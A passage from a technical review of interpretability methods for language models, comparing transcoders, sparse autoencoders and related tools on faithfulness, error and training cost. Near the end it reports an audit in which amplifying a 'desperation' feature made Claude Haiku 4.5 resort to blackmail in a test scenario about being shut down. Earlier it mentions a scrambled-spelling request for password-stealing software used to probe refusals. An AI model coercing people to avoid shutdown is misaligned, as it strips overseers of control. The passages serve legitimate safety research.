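Anthropic's comparison shows the same pattern. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". Both kinds of transcoder had 10 million features:

| | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.37 | 0.78 |

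These figures are for one prompt. On a test set of 260 prompts, the researchers found that switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change. Adding features also helped a lot, with diminishing returns.

The completeness scores are almost equal, so at a typical node per-layer transcoders leave about as much unexplained as the CLT does. Much of the gap in replacement scores probably comes from the longer paths in per-layer transcoder graphs. On another prompt, which asks for Copenhagen's country, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 80% of the influence survived each step with the CLT and 78% with per-layer transcoders, about 60% would reach the output with the CLT and about 40% with per-layer transcoders. This calculation is rough because it combines two prompts, but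 its results are close to the reported replacement scores.

A CLT's higher replacement score is weaker evidence than it seems, because part of it comes from merging chains of similar features. Merging leaves fewer steps where error can enter, even if the original model took the steps that were merged away.

### What raises the scores

*Cross-Layer TopK* reports more recent scores for four CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, each with about 33,000 features per layer. The TopK versions differ in how they share out the active features:

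| CLT | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, equal number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, shared across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, shared across layers for each token | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The best replacement score, 0.617, is almost the same as Anthropic's 0.61, but the models and prompts differ. The Qwen3 researchers used 100 prompts where the model was right but not too confident, and where the next token was rare and absent from the prompt. This excludes simple repetition, which graphs with frozen attention often explain very little.

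The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction error but the second-best replacement score. The researchers attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives influence more routes that avoid the error nodes. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) also found that the two measures can rank methods differently. It applied both scores to graphs of SAE features from 300 conversations. Features from a nested SAE scored higher than ordinary features combined over a whole turn, although the nested SAE had a slightly higher error when reconstructing individual tokens (0.167 compared with 0.162).

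Shabalin and Piotrowski point out that a graph containing all the MLP neurons gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0 without any extra training, because it leaves no reconstruction error. A replacement score therefore means little without the number of active units, and the useful comparison is between methods with the same number. On 30 prompts, the Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than neurons at 10 to 100 active units, but TopK transcoders did not.

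### What the scores leave out

The scores usually describe the whole graph, which is too large to read. Researchers can score a pruned graph by counting the removed nodes as errors. Ameisen and colleagues did this for the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
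| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to study in one sitting therefore explains noticeably less. The published diagrams are smaller still, and the researchers don't score them because they leave out necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem. The simple account of how the research model wrote "DAG" has no score of its own.

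A share of influence is also different from a share of the output. Suppose the correct token's logit is 0.5 higher than the next-highest token's, and an error node contributes 1 to that difference. The features could carry 90% of the influence, but without the error node's contribution the other token would have the higher logit.

On unusual prompts, errors can hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled spelling and capitals, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, presumably because the CLT's training data contained little text like this. The researchers therefore couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. This is a serious weakness for studying attempts to get around a model's safeguards, since those attempts are often written to look unlike normal text.

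When a method fails to learn a feature, the model itself can also seem to lack it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested whether Qwen3 models plan the number in sentences such as "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there", where that number determines whether "is" or "are" comes next. Features for the planned number appeared more often when the number was 1 than when it was higher. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models lack such representations for higher numbers or the transcoders had failed to learn them.

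None of the scores measures whether a person learns anything from a graph. The best available guide to that is probably still Lindsey and colleagues' impression that their graphs were satisfying for about a quarter of prompts.

### What the errors contain

One could try to eliminate these errors by training larger dictionaries. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, doubling the number of features lowered a CLT's reconstruction error by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If the trend for dictionary size continued, halving the error would take a dictionary about 76 times as large. This is a long extrapolation, because the researchers only tested dictionaries over a fourfold range of sizes. It also assumes that the error consists of features the dictionary hasn't learned yet.

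Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) tested that assumption for SAEs in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They use "dark matter" to mean the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. For each token, they computed the error vector, x − x̂, and tried to predict it from the activation x with a single matrix.

When an SAE is missing a feature, a matrix should be able to predict the resulting error from the original vector. In the earlier example, an SAE reconstructed (3, 1) as (3, 0) because it had dropped the feature for the second coordinate. A matrix that keeps the second coordinate and sets the first to zero would predict this error, (0, 1), exactly. Errors that the SAE introduces itself, for example by activating the wrong feature, need not follow such a fixed rule.

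Linear predictions captured about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. The half that couldn't be predicted linearly seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse than SAEs trained on the predictable half. Larger SAEs also mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. These results suggest that larger SAEs can recover part of the missing information but that another part will be much harder to capture.

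When the researchers put reconstructions into the model, the unpredictable half of the error accounted for a proportional share of the increase in loss. This makes it less likely that most of the error is harmless noise, one of the explanations Gao and colleagues had suggested for their error floor.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the unpredictable part without activating more features. Choosing the active features with a more careful search hardly helped. Using a linear transformation of an earlier layer's SAE output helped more, which suggests that some of what an SAE misses at one layer is available from an earlier layer's features.

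### Training on the output

Another response is to change what the SAE learns to reproduce. Ordinary training penalises an error's length, not its effect on the later layers. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead train the SAE on the model's output:

L = KL(p, p̂) + λ‖f(x)‖₁

Here p is the original model's next-token distribution, and p̂ is its distribution when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The second term is the usual penalty on active features.

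SAEs trained in this way preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary SAEs with fewer features, both in total and per input. The researchers found no reduction in interpretability. However, an SAE trained only to match the model's output can do so through different computations in the later layers, so they also tried a version that has to reproduce those layers' activations.

End-to-end training takes a lot of compute because every training step has to run the rest of the language model. In *Revisiting End-to-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) used less by training SAEs in the ordinary way and adding the output term only for the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. This reduced the loss increase by 20–50%, about as much as full end-to-end training.

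Karvonen got similar gains by leaving the SAE unchanged and adding a small trainable correction elsewhere. Combining the methods brought little further benefit, so they all seem to fix the same simple fault. On tests of the features themselves, some scores rose and others fell. A large part of the loss increase is therefore weak evidence of whether the SAE has found the right features, and two SAEs with equally good dictionaries could differ greatly in loss because only one had this final adjustment.

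The same problem affects comparisons between methods. Bushnaq and colleagues' parameter decomposition clearly outperformed transcoders until the researchers trained both on the same objective. A fair comparison of how well SAEs and transcoders reproduce an output would have to train both on that output, or neither.

### Replacing features with their descriptions

Every test so far uses the exact strength of each feature, which the SAE or transcoder computes from the activation. A person reading an explanation relies on the features' labels instead. Ameisen and colleagues list this as another major source of error, because their labels are usually much too coarse to explain when a feature is active and how strongly.

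In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a transcoder to imitate one MLP layer of a language model, then had another language model describe each of the transcoder's features. They replaced the transcoder's encoder with a language model that read each description and the surrounding text and predicted how active the feature should be. The transcoder's decoder turned these predictions into an output for the layer, and the rest of the original model ran as usual.

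Using the descriptions increased the model's loss by an amount statistically similar to the increase from replacing the transcoder's output with zeros. If the descriptions were complete, the model should have predicted text almost as well as it did with the intact transcoder. The test gave similar results with an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer.

This can happen even when most of the descriptions are good. Suppose a transcoder has 30,000 features, of which 30 are active on a token. If the language model correctly classifies 99% of the inactive features, it still marks about 300 of them as active. The decoder then adds ten times as many wrong directions as right ones. An error rate of 1% would look excellent in an ordinary interpretability test, which uses a few texts at a time.

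The test is very demanding and covered only one layer, and part of the failure may be due to the language model that predicted the strengths. Learning something from a graph doesn't require simulating thousands of inactive features, because the transcoder has already identified the active ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that descriptions need to be more detailed before they can do substantially better than zeros.

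## Whether the explanation follows the model's own steps

Even a replacement model that always gave the same output as the original could compute it differently. For example, one person may multiply by repeated addition and another by long multiplication, and both get the same answers. The difference matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it, because a model that only recalls answers may fail on new questions.

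Two sorting programs can produce the same output through different steps, but Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that transcoders have less freedom than this. Each transcoder has to reproduce its layer's real output after a single nonlinear step. If the two sorting programs had to match in memory after every operation, they would probably be the same program. Researchers have still built small examples in which transcoders take different steps from the original model.

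### Two steps reduced to one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a tiny network whose weights the researchers set by hand, so they knew its true steps. It takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each of which is +1 or −1. It outputs 1 if a differs from b and c differs from d, and 0 otherwise. In logical notation this is (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons:

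e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. In the opposite case f is 1, and if a and b are equal both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second layer has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and never activated a second-layer feature. Four of the eight each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected pairs that were equal and cancelled the corresponding intermediate results.

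A graph built from this CLT would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, but in the real network, the answer disappears if the second layer can't read the first layer's results. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the network perfectly, but their second-layer features read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

A simplified version of the shortcut computes the answer from the inputs in one step:

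i = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(b − a + c − d − 3) + ReLU(b − a − c + d − 3)

The shortcut agrees with the original network on all 16 inputs. But suppose a is 2, b is −1, and c and d are both 1. In the original network, e is 2, so i is 1. In the shortcut, no term is above zero, so i is 0.

When the researchers first published their results, a reader asked for a test of this kind on the trained CLT, using inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers called the idea interesting but said that faithfulness requires more, because two different procedures can give the same output for every possible input. The reader replied that unfaithfulness only matters when it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters, since a single layer could do the whole task. The researchers answered that a CLT is supposed to show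 how this network did the task, which was with two layers.

### Why training favours the shortcut

When the answer is 1, three of the real network's neurons are active, one for each pair of inputs and one in the second layer. A CLT that copied them would need three active features, while the shortcut needs only one, so its sparsity penalty is about a third as large.

Weakly active features also benefit, because the penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by joining each feature's decoder directions. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Nothing else in the loss rewards keeping the intermediate steps.

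The researchers suggest adding up the lengths for each layer separately, which would remove this discount. A reader who tried this with CLTs for Qwen3 saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. The researchers hadn't systematically tested either remedy. They also acknowledge that a lookup table, though easy to build for 16 inputs, may be infeasible for a language model.

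### Signs of skipping in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the penalty has the same effect in real models, CLTs should rely more on early-layer features than per-layer transcoders do. The researchers trained both kinds on GPT-2 small, with about 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. The researchers also built attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, all the layers contributed comparably to the top token, but with a CLT, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers.

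A faithful CLT would show some of the same pattern, because merging a chain of near-identical features moves activity to earlier layers even if no real step is lost. Merging can be hard to tell from skipping. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which their CLT reduced to features in the first layer. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other from layer to layer. If the original model does the same thing, the CLT's graph omits a real part of the mechanism, because it doesn't show this exchange.

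The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions about memorisation. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". In the per-layer graph, features that promote forms of "sell" combine with features for lists of present-tense verbs. This suggests that the model uses ordinary grammar plus a memorised correction. The CLT's graph has no counterpart to the verb-list features and runs mostly from individual tokens to the answer, which suggests pure memorisation.

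The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. These results show that the features can influence grammar beyond the MIT licence. They don't settle which graph is right, because an edit can work through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use, and the researchers accept that the step may be an artefact of the per-layer transcoders. A reader also suggested that the CLT had missed one feature in this case, which wouldn't demonstrate a general bias. The paper's abstract describes the evidence from real models as preliminary.

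### Memorising what the model hasn't memorised

A transcoder can be unfaithful even within a single layer. Olah studies a layer that returns the absolute value of each input, which two neurons per input can do exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When he trained a transcoder on random sparse inputs, it found almost exactly these units. He then replaced some of the training data with copies of a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), and the transcoder developed an extra feature that detects p and writes p:

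contribution to output = p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

Suppose λ is 1 and b is 2. At p the dot product is 3, so the feature has a strength of 1 and reproduces p by itself. This lowers the sparsity penalty, because one active feature replaces three. But the original layer doesn't treat p specially, so the transcoder has memorised something that the model hasn't. The degree of memorisation depended on the product of how often the point was repeated and how strong the pressure towards sparsity was. A point that made up 5% of the data was enough to produce such a feature.

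Licences are also repeated many times in ordinary text. This repetition could have produced the memorised account of the MIT licence in the CLT's graph, though neither study tested this.

### Matching the response to small changes

Small changes to the input can expose a memorised feature. At p, raising the first input by 0.1 raises only the first output of the real layer. In the transcoder it raises the first three outputs by 0.1 each, because they all come from the same feature. Olah therefore proposes penalising the difference between the layer's Jacobian, which contains all such responses, and the transcoder's during training:

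penalty = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Computing the full tables would take an enormous amount of computing power, so he estimates the penalty by comparing how the two respond to a change in a random direction. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, but some of the others remained slightly distorted.

A transcoder's match to the Jacobian could still be misleading, because a feature with large weights and a very negative offset can have a big effect on the Jacobian while barely active. A perfect match may also be undesirable. If the model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the layer's Jacobian will include faint responses unrelated to the active feature. Olah presents all of this as preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in it.

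Even so, the Jacobian is a useful check on real transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B and found that, in late layers, keeping only the most active neurons matched the real layer's Jacobian at least as well as a public transcoder did. This required no training, although the transcoder reconstructed the layer's output better. Similarly, in a small language model built by Korznikov and colleagues, a transcoder had a reconstruction error of just 1%, but its features only partly matched the true neurons.

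### Disturbing the model

Nobody knows the true steps of a large language model, so researchers change something inside it and check whether the explanation predicts the effect. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much the output changed. A feature's total influence in the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activity.

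They also measured how removing each feature affected later features. The size of these effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they have no relationship. So removing a feature from the original model usually had a comparatively strong effect on the features that the graph showed it influencing strongly.

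The graphs clearly contain information about the model, but a ranking is a lenient test because it doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. The researchers also ignored signs, so an influence could count as confirmed even if it worked in the opposite direction to the prediction. With attention frozen, direct links are almost certain to be confirmed, as in the Dallas case, so only the indirect effects through other features are a real test. The figure of 0.72 combines direct and indirect effects.

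A stricter experiment compared how the same change affected the residual stream of the original model and of the local replacement model at each later layer. One layer after the change, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, which means they pointed about 37 degrees apart, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent, because if two effects have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared length of their difference is 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4 times the squared length of either one.

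The discrepancies grew considerably in later layers, and the predicted size of the effects became much less accurate than their predicted direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is the cause, because the original model can rescale a disturbance as it grows and the local replacement model can't.

Larger CLTs did worse on this test, even though they had lower reconstruction errors and better graph scores. Their predictions of direction were slightly worse, and their predictions of size deteriorated more. This counts strongly against the idea that scale alone will make transcoders trustworthy. Per-layer transcoders predicted direction about as well as CLTs. They had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest ones errors then built up slightly faster. The experiment didn't find the clear advantage for per-layer transcoders that the XOR network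 might suggest.

Case studies such as the one about Dallas and Austin succeed despite these errors partly because their tests are less strict. The researchers change whole groups of features, often by several times their normal strength, and check that the effects go in the expected direction. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level but have substantial room for improvement.

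Another way to test an imitation is to replace only some of the layers. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) did this with transcoders that make a base model imitate a version of it trained to reason. Without a training term called the bridging loss, the imitation's internal activations still closely matched the target's, but the layers weren't interchangeable: mixing the two models' layers changed the output much more than it did with the term included. With the term, the output came steadily closer to the target's as more of the target's layers were used, which suggests that each imitation layer was reproducing the step it replaced rather than correcting earlier mistakes.

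### A known mechanism seen through a CLT

For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues found neurons in GPT-2 small that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. A CLT can be compared with these neurons. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the same model. The CLT reached 59% token accuracy with 79 active features per token. The study used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to select influential features, then varied the starting year to see how each feature's effect changed.

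Many of the features were relevant, and the researchers found them without the laborious experiments of the original study. But several behaved differently from the neurons. One of the most influential promotes years above about 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the war began in 90. Another has an effect only when the starting year is 11, and mostly promotes numbers close to 11. A third promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task needs. A fourth promotes even numbers after odd ones, and is also active in phrases such as "pros and cons", just before the second of two contrasting words.

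Goodfire says some of the narrow features look more like special-case lookups than the original neurons do, much as sparsity replaced a general rule with a list of cases in the toy examples. However, the comparison can't show that the CLT is unfaithful, because many narrow features may add up to the same general rule, and the researchers measured each feature's effect on the output separately. They also selected the features using a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Choosing features across many starting years might have produced a cleaner circuit.

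### Whether links predict interventions better than labels

If the links between features reflect how the model works, they should help researchers predict which features will change its behaviour. In a May 2026 update from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two CLT features that are active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Both respond to text about green and promote words related to green. But suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

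Their links to later features explain the difference. The first connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, which suggests that it should matter when the model is asked for a colour's code. When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green and suppressed this second feature, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

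They then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
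|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its links to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were hardly better than guessing, at least for features chosen because they look alike. The links helped only modestly. In a group of four, a score of 0.355 corresponds to ranking the right feature second on average.

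It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the links themselves. The researchers ranked the links by Ameisen and colleagues' adjusted weights, which depend partly on which features are active together. A list of features that tend to be active together might also have helped, but none of the four conditions tested this separately.

The method has already been useful in an audit. Among several features related to desperation, only one had links that suggested experiencing and acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening this feature, but none of the others, made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down.

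### What sparse autoencoders avoid

SAEs avoid this kind of unfaithfulness because they describe activations the model has already computed, not the steps that produced them. Olah argues that if an SAE's features are readable and account for an activation, they are a valid way to understand what the activation contains, even if they turn out to be awkward for understanding the computation.

In the XOR network, an ideal SAE on the residual stream would find the intermediate results after the first layer and the final answer after the second, so it would reveal the stage that the CLT hid. But it would not show whether the second layer used the intermediate results or the original inputs, because the inputs are still in the residual stream and the list of features would be the same either way. To find out, researchers have to trace links through the original layer, as Marks and colleagues did,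 and accept that those links may change with the prompt.

### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

Another option is to use SAEs to describe what the activations contain and a different kind of model to describe how a layer changes them. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues propose one such model, the MOLT, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*. They suspect that transcoders break computations into unnecessarily small pieces. In the addition circuit, for example, a transcoder has separate features for particular pairs of digits, although other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically and can add them with simple transformations.

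A MOLT imitates an MLP layer with a sum of matrices, of which only a few are active at once:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) × (U_t V_t x)

The first part works like a transcoder feature's encoder. It compares the input with a direction e_t and an offset b_t, and φ keeps the transform switched off unless the match is strong enough. An active transform multiplies the input by a matrix, U_t V_t, so what it adds to the output depends on the rest of the input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same direction. The matrix is low-rank, so it can only use and produce a limited number of independent directions.

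Suppose a model represents the last digit of a number as one of ten evenly spaced points on a circle. Adding 3 then means rotating the point by three tenths of a circle. A transcoder might need ten features for this, one for each starting digit, whereas a single transform that is active on "+3" could perform the rotation for every digit.

Lindsey and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders with equal numbers of parameters on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. MOLTs had much lower reconstruction errors for the same number of active units, and the smallest MOLTs outperformed transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were substantially closer to the real layer's. The transcoders' Jacobians became less accurate as their dictionaries grew, while the MOLTs' were more stable. The transcoder result agrees with what Ameisen and colleagues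 found when they disturbed the model.

Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers counted active units. The transforms had ranks between 32 and 512, so one active transform can respond to hundreds of independent changes in the input, while one active transcoder feature can respond to only one. A MOLT can therefore match the layer more closely with the same number of active units, but there is much more to explain about each unit.

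It is fairly easy to see when a transform is active (one responds to full stops, another to Spanish text), but harder to describe what it does to its input. The researchers trained SAEs before and after the layer and looked for the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but they found the results difficult to interpret. They had more success with attribution graphs for particular prompts, in which they labelled each edge between SAE features with the transforms that carried it. Some of these transforms performed recognisable operations, but many edges passed through transforms that were active on common words such as "is". In one case, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a transform for France, so the transform's label added almost nothing to what the two features already showed.

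## What each method costs as models grow

The methods differ enormously in how much they cost to train. A linear probe on Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 weights and an offset, and tracing circuits through the model's own neurons requires no training. A CLT for the same model can have 65 billion parameters, about 25 times as many as the model. A laboratory could spend the same money on wider SAEs or on per-layer transcoders with more features, so a fair comparison has to give each method the same budget.

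### The training bill

Suppose a dictionary has F features in total, and the language model has L layers and a residual stream of d dimensions. In SAEs and per-layer transcoders, each feature has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, so

parameters = 2Fd

A CLT feature also has one encoder direction, but it needs a decoder direction for its own layer and for every later one. That means L decoder directions for a feature in the first layer and one for a feature in the last, or roughly L/2 on average:

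parameters ≈ Fd(1 + L/2)

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. The table applies these rules to two Gemma 2 models and adds the published CLT estimates for those models from Ameisen and colleagues. An H100-hour is one hour of work by an Nvidia H100 chip, which Ameisen and colleagues assume runs at half its maximum speed.

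| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Width and layers | 2,304 and 26 | 3,584 and 42 |
| Features in total | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Per-layer transcoders: parameters | 9.2 billion | 36 billion |
| Per-layer transcoders: operations | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
| CLT: parameters | 65 billion | 390 billion |
| CLT: operations | 3.9 × 10²⁰ | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
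| CLT: Anthropic's estimate | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
| CLT: H100-hours | 210 | 3,844 |

The simple rule comes within 3% of both of Anthropic's estimates. The CLT for the larger model takes 18 times as much compute as the one for the smaller model. The extra features account for a factor of 2.5, the extra tokens for 3, and the greater width and depth for about 1.6 each. Of these, only depth increases the compute for a CLT but not for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features.

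Larger dictionaries also need longer training. Ameisen and colleagues increased the number of training steps almost in proportion to the number of features, so doubling a dictionary nearly quadruples the training compute. If the trend in *Cross-Layer TopK* continued, halving a CLT's reconstruction error would take a dictionary 76 times as large, which would need several thousand times as much compute on this schedule.

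Ameisen and colleagues trained their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features, on about 16 billion tokens. Anthropic hasn't published the model's width or depth. If both matched Gemma 2 9B's, this run would have taken over 120,000 H100-hours, 32 times the estimate in the table.

### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders at equal cost

Training a CLT feature takes about seven times as much compute as training a per-layer feature in a 26-layer model, and about five times as much in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. Anthropic's published comparison of replacement scores used dictionaries with equal numbers of features, so the CLT used about five times as much training compute.

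Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs do better than per-layer transcoders on some measures and about as well on others, even when both use the same amount of compute. They attribute this to CLTs needing far fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires.

Lindsey and colleagues, in their joint replication, reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 for 100 million tokens, giving the per-layer transcoders four times as many features so that both kinds had roughly the same number of parameters. On 260 prompts, CLTs generally had higher replacement scores for the same number of active features, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". The pattern was the same in Llama 3.2 1B.

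This is reasonable evidence that CLTs are worth the compute they use if the goal is a high replacement score. But a high score doesn't prove that a graph follows the model's own steps, and nobody seems to have compared how well the two methods predict the effects of interventions when both use the same amount of compute.

Skip transcoders may offer some of the benefits of a CLT with less compute, because their linear path carries earlier features' effects forward through later layers. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip paths reduced reconstruction error but didn't improve replacement scores in GPT-2, though they helped somewhat in Llama 3.2 1B. They suggest that the linear path also carries forward the errors of earlier layers. McDougall and colleagues had better results with Gemma 3 1B. On a prompt much like Anthropic's acronym example, skip paths reduced the number of features needed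 to account for a given share of the influence, in both CLTs and per-layer transcoders. This result comes from a single prompt, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

The other candidate is the incremental CLT, in which features share the decoder directions that write to each layer. It can run with as few operations as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. It did no better than per-layer transcoders with the same number of parameters, but matched an ordinary CLT when a skip path was added. Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating that result.

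### Skipping the zeros

The rule of six operations per parameter assumes that the computer multiplies by every feature's strength, although nearly all the strengths are zero. Sparse kernels, which are GPU programs that skip the zeros, help CLTs most because CLTs have so many decoder directions. Ameisen and colleagues didn't use them but estimate that they could cut a CLT's operations by a factor of up to L/2, which is 13 for Gemma 2 2B. That would remove most of the difference in compute between the two kinds of transcoder.

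Skipping the zeros reduces the running time by less than it reduces the number of multiplications. Lindsey and colleagues timed several kernels on about a million tokens and 524,288 features, with 128 features active per token, so only one in 4,096 multiplications remained. The fastest kernels took 0.84 seconds, while an H100 at half speed could do the entire multiplication, zeros included, in about 4.5 seconds. The GPU has to fetch a decoder direction from memory for each active feature, which takes much longer than the arithmetic.

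Sparse kernels don't shrink the dictionary either, since any feature might be active on the next token. Lindsey and colleagues could store the parameters in 16 bits, but the optimiser also keeps two running averages for each parameter, and training became unstable unless these used 32 bits. Each parameter then takes 10 bytes, so the 65-billion-parameter CLT for Gemma 2 2B needs about 650 gigabytes, slightly more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. Per-layer transcoders with as many features need 92 gigabytes in total, and a researcher can train them one layer at a time, using under 4 gigabytes for each.

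A CLT that doesn't fit on one chip has to be split across several. Each chip stores some of the features and computes their part of the prediction, and the chips add their parts together. A CLT predicts every layer's output at once, so for a model with L layers, the chips exchange L times as much data as they would for a transcoder at one layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore advise spending more time optimising the network between chips when training a CLT. A group with one server is likely to run out of memory or network capacity before it runs out of computing time.

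### Storing activations

Training also needs activations from the language model. Researchers can compute them once and store them, or run the model again for every training run. The better choice depends on how much compute the dictionary takes to train. Running Gemma 2 9B on a token takes about 18 billion operations, while training an SAE with 16,000 features on the resulting activations takes about 0.7 billion. Running the model is therefore most of the compute, so it makes sense to store the activations and train many SAEs on them. Training the 5-million-feature CLT in the table takes over 2 trillion operations per token, so the compute needed to run the model is negligible in comparison.

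Storage grows with the number of layers. Saving the input and output of all 16 MLP layers of Llama 3.2 1B for a billion tokens takes

10⁹ tokens × 16 layers × 2 vectors × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 131 terabytes

which agrees with the figure of over 130 terabytes that Lindsey and colleagues give.

Storing all the activations also lets researchers shuffle the tokens thoroughly, so that each training step uses a mixture of texts. Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs trained without shuffling were significantly worse, but Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping it made training less stable and had little effect on the final result. *Cross-Layer TopK* shuffled only partially when training CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base. It computed activations during training, kept 512 random tokens from each text, and drew training batches from a buffer of about 164,000 tokens. This needs very little storage, and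 the resulting CLTs had replacement scores similar to Anthropic's, so a small group can probably do without a full shuffle.

### The two Gemma Scope releases

Training a complete set of SAEs for a model takes a lot of computing and storage. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides SAEs for three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions with different sparsity. The team trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. In total, they used over a fifth of the computing that had gone into training GPT-3.

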